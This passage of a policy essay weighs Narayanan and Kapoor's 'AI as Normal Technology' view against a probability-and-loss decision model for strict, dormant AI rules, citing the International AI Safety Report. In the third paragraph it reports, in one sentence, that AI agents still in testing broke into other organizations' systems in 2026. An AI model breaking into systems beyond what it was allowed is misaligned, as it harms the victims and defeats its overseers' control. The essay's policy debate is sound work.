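Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to respond with ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and sector regulators. They distrust policies designed for superintelligence, because nobody can estimate the probabilities that would justify them. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather build resilience,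 the ability to absorb shocks of many kinds, and collect better evidence.

Their objection to probabilities also applies to the decision model. Nobody has a reliable value of p for a system that does not exist. L is no more reliable, and a large enough L can make heavy rules look right for almost any technology. At L = 999 the limit on p is 0.001, and a critic could probably claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for any new invention. Fusion avoided this problem because British officials could calculate the worst possible radiation dose, so opponents could not claim an arbitrarily large one.

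Light rules also depend on a guess. At L = 9, an official who prefers them without a trigger is betting that the chance of a high hazard is below 10 percent, and the lack of a reliable estimate does not make that bet safer. The argument from slow adoption is also weaker than it was in 2025. The agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 were still in testing, so slow adoption by customers did not protect the victims. It is still a good argument about jobs, schools and hospitals, where people decide how quickly to use a tool and a rule meant for runaway agents would be a poor fit.

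Narayanan and Kapoor are right that early rules can do lasting damage. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio chaired the report, Kapoor helped write it and Narayanan advised its writers, but it recommends no policy. The two camps can agree on collecting evidence through incident reports and outside access to models. They disagree on whether governments should also write the strict rules in advance and leave them dormant.

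A dormant rule imposes little burden until something triggers it, which answers part of the worry about regulating speculative systems. It becomes a burden if it is triggered by mistake, or if it comes to apply to everyone as the technology improves.
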